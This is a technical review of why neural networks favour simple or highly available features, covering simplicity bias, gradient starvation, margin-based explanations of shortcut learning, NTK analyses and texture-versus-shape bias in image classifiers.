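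Designers don't deliberately add a simplicity bias to a network, as they do convolution. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to stochastic gradient descent. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) examined untrained networks and attributed it to the architecture instead.

Their main example was a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, almost all of which it can express. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would hardly ever have seen one twice. Instead, the frequencies followed a curve that gives the commonest function a probability of about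 1.1%, and every function that appeared often was simple. The pattern agrees with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. A larger convolutional network showed a similar pattern in how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

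Any single simple function is vastly more probable than any single complex one, but complex functions as a group are not rare. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a nearly flat distribution of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The common summary that "most parameter settings give simple functions" is therefore slightly too strong.

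An idealised calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose the true function has complexity 20 and the network is trained on labels for 64 of the 128 inputs. The true function has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. An unrelated function matches all 64 labels by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the chance matches at each level of complexity have a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴, which is negligible beside 2⁻²⁰. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a weight of 2⁻¹²⁸, and the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the labels would have a total weight of 2⁻⁶⁴. The true function would then be no more likely than any other function that fits, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

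To test whether a bias towards simplicity causes good generalisation or only correlates with it, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, random weights with a larger spread produce complex functions more often. They trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 until they fitted 64 of 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with a spread of 8, which have the weaker bias, made many more mistakes. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average one, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. A larger spread also increased the error of networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10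 photographs.

A larger spread could also affect training, so the optimiser could still be a cause. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions using only the distribution under random weights and the fit to the data. The predictions captured the main trends without reference to gradient descent. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier found that two variants of gradient descent produced individual functions about as often as random sampling from networks that fit the data, though with some scatter.

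There is also evidence that the optimiser helps networks generalise. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares trained networks with networks sampled at random until they fit the data. Extra depth harmed generalisation in both groups, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Extra width did not harm the random networks, but it significantly improved the trained ones because gradient descent found solutions with larger margins between the right answer and the alternatives. Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimiser adds useful preferences of its own. They use the architecture to explain why large networks generalise at all, and treat what makes one network better than another as a separate question. That distinction seems right on present evidence, although random sampling is so inefficient that the closest comparisons come from very small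 tasks.

### Learning the preference for each task

If simplicity bias comes from the architecture, designers should be able to change it by changing a component. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose to change the activation function, which converts the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had found that ReLU is an important source of the bias.

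Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. In each round, they trained a network from new random weights with the curve fixed, then moved the points to reduce the network's loss on held-out data. Finally, they froze the curve and trained ordinary networks with it to compare it with ReLU on equal terms.

They measured the complexity of a trained network by following its output along straight lines between pairs of training examples. On each line, they subtracted the steady change from one end value to the other, then added up the sizes of the remaining rises and falls to get the total variation. An output that climbs evenly from 0 to 1 scores zero. One that takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 at four evenly spaced points scores about 2.7.

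For image classification, the learned activation functions improved very little on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles the widely used GeLU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that worked about as well. So ReLU is close to one good solution for these tasks, but there are others.

The result on the same pictures was different when the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a handwritten seven, which is called regression. This makes the target much less smooth, because a 1 and a 7 look alike but are far apart as numbers. The table shows the percentage accuracy after rounding to the nearest class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

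| Activation function | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

Each curve beat ReLU on the data it came from. More complex networks also tended to be more accurate, which was not the case in classification. But a curve that works well on one data set can hurt performance on another. The curve from CIFAR-10 lowered the score on MNIST by 19 points, although both tasks had the same form.

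Tabular data often contains abrupt changes too, for example between one day of the week and the next. On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions did as well as the trees, and sometimes better when each column had its own curve. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and for some it was low enough for ReLU networks to do well.

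In algorithmic tasks such as addition modulo 27, where the count returns to zero after 26, ReLU networks often memorise the training examples long before they suddenly succeed on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Teney and colleagues' search produced wave-shaped curves, which suit a repeating pattern, and networks using them learned about ten times faster. A single curve learned jointly on 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Some networks with learned curves later lost accuracy on new examples as training continued, and the researchers could not explain why.

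The researchers also created a shortcut deliberately by joining a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph in each picture. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, though with enough training they drifted back to the digit. To find that function, the researchers had to supply validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label. They used the same method to find a function that favoured the digit. The search could produce either preference, and the researchers chose which one through the validation set they built.

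These experiments used small, fully connected networks, so they don't show that large modern models would gain as much. Complexity alone also cannot explain the differences in accuracy, because on SVHN, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

### Distilling a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to transfer an explicit preference to a network. The preference was a Bayesian prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Here the hypotheses were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the language AⁿBⁿ contains strings with any number of A's followed by the same number of B's. The prior favoured languages that can be defined with few basic operations.

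Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, describe how McCoy and Griffiths distilled a Bayesian prior into a neural network. In each of 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights, from which the next copy would start, to reduce the error on such tests. On 56 test languages, the finished network learned about as well as an earlier Bayesian program and much better than standard networks. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, reported a similar success with concepts that people learn from a few examples.

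Well and colleagues deny that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout, whereas this network only starts from favourable weights and then minimises the ordinary loss. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each language for just 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued training to about 55 passes, the network overfitted, most clearly on languages with many different valid strings. Teney and colleagues also note that further training can erase the effect of the starting weights, whereas an activation function stays in place.

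The original test also used only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which the network had probably seen in training. After 1,000 examples of AⁿBⁿ, none with n above 16, the network scored perfectly on that test. Well and colleagues then tested whether it could predict where longer strings should end. It was correct up to n = 38 but predicted the end too early beyond that, and training on 100,000 examples raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the exact rule, which has no limit. Still, 38 is more than twice the longest training case, so the network had learned more than a list of strings. Well and colleagues give no figures for a standard network on this test, so it is hard to say how much of this generalisation came from the starting weights.

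Part of the disagreement is about what the term "inductive bias" means. Favourable starting weights count as an inductive bias, as do the weights that a language model carries over from pretraining. But Well and colleagues require a distribution over hypotheses. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* sets out to learn something closer to this, a prior over all of a network's weights estimated from many data sets.

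Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that the network gained reusable parts from the 25,000 rounds, such as a counter, rather than a general preference for short definitions. They found that training on one language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism. For example, AⁿBⁿ requires counting, while the simpler language ab, abab, ababab does not. This supports their proposal because a network could learn a counter from one language, whereas a preference for short definitions would be hard to learn that way.

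## How training chooses between competing features

Architecture and starting weights influence which rule a network learns, but gradient descent also favors some rules over others, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), which is (4, 1) when the label is +1 and (−4, −1) when the label is −1. The sign of either number gives the label. The model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts +1 if the score is positive.

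Training starts with both weights at zero and uses the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the margin, the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Every example in this data set has the margin 4w₁ + w₂, and each step of gradient descent adds

η × 1/(1 + e^m) × (4, 1)

to the weights. The steps get smaller as the margin grows, but they always point in the direction (4, 1). The weights therefore stay in the ratio 4:1 however long training lasts.

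If the weights are (4c, c), the large feature contributes 16c to the score of a positive example and the small feature contributes c. A feature's scale affects both its input value and the weight it acquires, so a fourfold difference in scale becomes a sixteenfold difference in influence. If the large feature reverses at test time, a positive example becomes (−4, 1) and is misclassified, with a score of −16c + c = −15c. If the small feature reverses instead, the score is 15c and the example is still classified correctly. The weights (0, 1) would fit the training data perfectly and still give correct classifications if the large feature reversed, but gradient descent from zero never reaches them.

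Nothing in the data makes the large feature a shortcut. The same preference would help if the small feature were the one that changed.

### Gradient starvation

The large feature also slows learning of the small one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the small feature's weight is about 0.44 after 1,000 steps. It would be about 4.57 if the large feature were always zero. The large feature quickly raises the margin m, which shrinks the factor 1/(1 + e^m) and leaves little gradient for other features.

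Learning one feature can slow the learning of another, an effect that Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues called gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their analysis, every example contained one feature and only some contained a second, and the common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition. Each feature has a strength s in the training data, and the trained network has a response z* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

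dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening feature 1 makes the trained network respond less to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for a very wide network, which they treated as linear in its parameters, when two features of unequal strength are weakly coupled through the same examples.

They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

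If high confidence keeps a network from learning other features, penalising confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a method called spectral decoupling, which adds (λ/2)ŷ² to the loss, where ŷ is the network's output. They trained networks to separate coloured handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. Random errors in the labels limited any rule based on shape to 75%.

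The penalised network had still learned to use colour. On blank coloured pictures, both networks scored 9.4%, far below chance, because both relied on colour, which now usually indicated the wrong label. But the penalised network's colour-based predictions were less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh them. The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so designers who do not know how conditions will change should expect a smaller benefit.

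Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a network that studies a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, almost no loss is left for it to learn chess from. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network does not also learn chess. If every future game also had arrows, gradient starvation would be useful because it would keep the network from fitting weaker and noisier features. They suggest this is partly why large networks do not overfit more.

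### The margin explanation

Training can also favour a feature that is sometimes wrong over one that never is. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the stable feature, was the label itself. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. A linear model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The stable feature alone would have given 100% on both.

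Many settings of the weights separate the two classes in such data. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Earlier work had proved that their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In the two-feature case, this solution is (4/17, 1/17), with a sum of squares of 1/17. Using only the small feature would require a weight of 1, making the sum of squares 17 times as large.

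The shortcut in Puli and colleagues' task also needs only a small weight, since a weight of 0.1 on it gives as much margin as a weight of 1 on the stable feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 exceptions, but the model can memorise these using their noise values. Adding an exception's noise values to the weights, with the sign of its label, raises its margin by the sum of 298 squares, or about 298 units. For any other example, the margin changes by a sum of 298 products that are as often negative as positive, so the change is typically only about 17 units in either direction. The model can therefore correct the exceptions without doing much harm elsewhere.

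Memorised noise is useless on new examples. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a similar pattern of errors.

Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut. The result covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem can occur without excess parameters.

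Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that rise again once a margin exceeds a target, which pushes all margins towards the same value. A shortcut makes margins unequal because it raises them on most examples and lowers them on the exceptions. In their linear task, only a model that uses the stable feature alone gives every example the same margin. On Waterbirds, four of these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. One of the four, spectral decoupling, also works in the linear task, even though an assumption of the gradient starvation proof fails there. Puli and colleagues therefore argue that equal margins explain spectral decoupling's success better than gradient starvation does.

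Equalising margins would not help in the two-feature case, because all margins there are equal whatever the weights. The method works only if the training data contain exceptions.

### Simple features and slabs

A feature's simplicity, as well as its scale, can affect whether a network relies on it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. A linear feature needs only one piece because a gap separates all its positive examples from all its negative ones. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces and seven bands need six.

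One of their data sets had 50 features, of which one was linear and 49 had five slabs. Each feature could predict the label perfectly by itself. After training, the researchers used a randomisation test, in which they replaced a feature's value in each test example with a value drawn at random from the data. This breaks the feature's link with the label but leaves the other features intact. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends entirely on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores it.

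Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features at once had no effect on their answers. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even for a wide network with 249 slab features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

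The researchers then made the simple feature unreliable. In 10% of the examples, they drew its value from the gap between the classes, where it carried no information about the label. A rule based on this feature could therefore reach at most 95% accuracy, because it would be right on only about half of those examples. Each of the other features, now with seven slabs, still allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and randomising the simple feature again reduced them to chance. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

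A preference for simplicity usually helps a network generalise, but it lowered these networks' accuracy on an in-distribution test by about five points. Their training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, so they had fitted most of the uninformative examples without learning the slabs, much as Puli and colleagues' model had fitted its exceptions through noise.

Shah and colleagues describe this behaviour as a failure to find a large margin, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute it to training that enlarges the margin. The two groups define margin differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an example to the boundary in the input space, which would be larger if the network used all 50 features. Puli and colleagues mean the margin that gradient descent enlarges, which is relative to the size of the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in the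 space of its hidden units and a small one in the input space.

The two explanations also apply to different cases. Simplicity cannot explain why a model relies on one linear feature rather than another, as in Puli and colleagues' task. A theorem about linear models does not predict which of two features a nonlinear network will use when one needs a boundary with several pieces. Shah and colleagues also claim that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones, but they could not test this hypothesis with their artificial data sets.

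### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set out to separate how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can use it. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. For examples with label y, each feature follows a bell curve with variance 1 and mean yμ, so the two classes overlap. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

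ρ = P(y = sign(z)), with μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for bell curves. A predictivity of 90% requires μ = 1.28.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification factors α_s and α_c control availability. A larger factor makes a feature more prominent in the input without adding any information about the label. The researchers also had a second way to vary availability, called nesting, in which they passed a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers, so that the network had to undo them to recover it.

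Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, because even the best possible classifier would use it a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with that classifier. They tested both on a grid of n = 900 combinations of the two features and calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,ᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,ᵢ)| ),

where ŷᵢ is the answer for point i, coded as 1 or 0. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the difference:

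bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. An eight-layer network instead favoured the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and it could favour a less predictive shortcut if that shortcut was available enough. One network illustrated in the paper had a bias of 0.53. Nesting the core feature more deeply also increased the bias.

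Bias grew with network depth when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and had a predictivity of 85%. Networks with a single hidden layer were nearly unbiased if that layer was linear, but clearly biased if it used ReLU or tanh.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures. Each picture contained a circle and a square in random positions, and the colour of each shape encoded the value of one feature. The circle was the shortcut, and the researchers varied its area from 400 to 2,000 pixels. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, relied more on the circle as it grew, although its colour was no more informative than before. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. The researchers found a similar effect in photographs from Waterbirds, where enlarging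 the bird or removing parts of the background in the training pictures made networks more accurate on pictures where bird and background conflicted.

### Why overlapping classes change the result

Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, whereas a linear model in the two-feature case gave the larger feature 16 times as much influence, because the data were different. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so no model can get every example right, and one balance between the features gives the lowest average error. If a feature is multiplied by four, the model needs only a quarter of the weight on it to reach the same balance. Gradient descent moves toward that balance, though it may take longer to find the right weight for a faint feature.

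In the two-feature case, the classes are separable and every example contains the features in the same proportion. Any pair of weights for which 4w₁ + w₂ is positive classifies every example correctly. The data provide no basis for choosing among these pairs, so the result depends on the starting point and the path of training, and the path depends on scale.

The loss function does not explain this difference. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, but the two-feature model would favor the large feature just as strongly under that loss. Squared error is zero whenever 4w₁ + w₂ = 1, and gradient descent starting from zero weights would stop at (4/17, 1/17), where the large feature contributes 16 times as much to the score as the small one.

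Even with overlap, availability affects which decision boundary a nonlinear network learns, because the network can form many boundaries that fit a finite training set about equally well.

### An XOR signal with a linear shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks the competition between features throughout the training of a nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the XOR function. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions.

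A small weight on the shortcut lowers the loss immediately. But a neuron makes progress on XOR only if it already combines the first two values in roughly the right way. If θ is the size of the starting weights, the early growth per step is approximately

shortcut weight: η(|w| + θ)

XOR weight: at most η(|w| + θ/√d), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Both weights can grow exponentially at similar rates, but each training step also adds a larger amount to the shortcut's weight. This advantage is about tenfold for 100 input values and a hundredfold for 10,000.

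LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases, whose lengths below are approximate and omit constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d) / (η√d) | In every neuron, the shortcut weight takes the same sign as the output weight, so the two reinforce each other |
| Ib | log(log d) / η | The shortcut weight grows exponentially until it determines almost every answer |
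| II | log d / η | The shortcut weight grows more slowly, and its large margins suppress the growth of the XOR weight |

The suppression in Phase II resembles gradient starvation. When the shortcut gives ordinary examples a margin of γ, their contribution to the gradient shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ). The XOR weight, which grew slowly in Phase I, now almost stops growing.

The main theorem covers extreme correlations, where the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. When a network has trained for about as long as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. The theorem does not rule out the network learning XOR with much more training.

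LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that it can when the share of exceptions stays constant. The shortcut weight stops growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability. With 10% exceptions, this happens when the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. The exceptions still produce a loss at that point, and the network can reduce it further only by learning XOR. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

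R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

The table uses their formula to show when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight if the XOR weight starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.396 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

When exceptions to the shortcut are rare, the network therefore learns the intended rule later, but it can still learn it. In simulations with ten neurons and enough exceptions, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. Separate parts of the network then represented the two features, and the network never fully forgot the shortcut. But in a run with 10% exceptions, the shortcut still strongly suppressed XOR in the final phase, so the single-neuron formula may be too optimistic for a whole network. Some correction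 methods assume that networks learn shortcuts first, and others assume that they eventually learn both features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found a similar early phase without assuming a shortcut. When the starting weights are tiny, the network's outputs are close to zero and its neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron grows at a rate that depends on its direction, so those pointing in the few directions with the fastest growth soon dominate. The data determine these directions, and adding neurons does not create new ones. On data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias towards a few features became stronger late in training, so they suggested that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions. Their experiments on images that combine a digit with a photograph supported this.

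### Shortcuts in the kernel

The neural tangent kernel is another way to study the order of learning. This function measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, it stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs that training can learn independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Under squared error, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 16 and 1, the slower one still has 75% of its error when the error in the faster one has fallen to 1%.

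Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to explain their results. They proved that a linear network's sensitivity to two features does not depend on how much each is amplified. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. If the features' predictivities were 90% and 85%, the less predictive one would need only about 24% more amplification for the network to be more sensitive to it. This result shows the direction of the bias but little about its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, and the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve and assumes that examples in each class lie close together.

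Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of tight classes. They analysed a linear network on data that form clusters, most of which contain the shortcut. Features associated with the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, so the network learns them first. These features also keep more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the feature of cluster k has the size

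π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with centres at distance 1 that hold 90% and 10% of the data. If v is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. If v is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. With tight clusters, the model can fit the rare one at almost no cost. When the examples are scattered, every weight also adds noise to the outputs, and the error falls only if enough examples benefit.

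Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning has causes other than the pursuit of large margins. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the balance between features approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the larger clusters. This result is compatible with those of Puli and colleagues, whose task has a stable feature that equals the label exactly and has no scatter. It also fits the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because the weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the best linear fit to the training data. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance on a feature when they measure bias.

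Lim and colleagues estimated availability in photographs by measuring how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. They tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people are women. In both datasets, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test data, so they already knew what it had learned. For handwritten digits, they built the shortcut themselves by adding a patch in the corner, and availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 7 × 7.

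A designer could compute this measure for any suspected shortcut before conditions change. High availability would show that a network is likely to learn the feature early. But core features can be highly available too, and the kernel contains no information about which rule the designer intended. Lim and colleagues also found that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels.

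## Texture, shape and background in image recognition

Researchers can set how predictive and how available each feature is in an artificial data set, but not in an ordinary photograph. In a photograph of a cat, the outline of the body, the fur and the sofa underneath all point to the same label, so a correct answer does not show which of them the network used. Researchers therefore edit the picture, either to make the cues point to different labels and see which label the network chooses, or to weaken one cue and measure how far accuracy drops. The two methods have given conflicting results for texture.

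### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 categories such as "bear" or "clock", and 48 pictures of textures. They then used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to produce 1,280 conflict images.

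Four convolutional networks classified the images. All four had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and all four had recognised every source picture correctly. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

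where n_s is the number of answers that named the shape's category and n_t the number that named the texture's. Answers that named neither do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that image-recognition networks could classify ImageNet pictures without assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, although many researchers had assumed that they worked this way. A BagNet, which uses only small patches of a picture, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures when the patches were 9 × 9 pixels, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

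They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The BagNet's accuracy on this stylised set was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to rely on shape. It also coped better with most kinds of noise and distortion, though not with blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after the usual training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one brought accuracy back up to 76.7%.

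Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of the preference for texture. In one test, they trained networks on images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their architecture did not prevent them from learning shape.

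The training data, including how it was cropped, had the largest effect. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a picture, and a crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2% without any stylised pictures. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

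The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary training with labels and the same alterations. A network that used attention in place of convolution scored 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of its convolutional counterpart.

Networks that classified images by texture still extracted information about shape, but made little use of it in their final answers. A simple linear classifier using the output of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer could identify the shape category of a conflict image 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

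### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when the cues conflict and still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the 2019 experiment measured only a preference for texture when cues conflict, and that many readers mistook this for reliance on texture in general. They also object that the texture in the test images includes colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covers more pixels and is more available. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

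Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares destroys the overall arrangement but leaves many parts whole. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, which removes what they call local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered pictures. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

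| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

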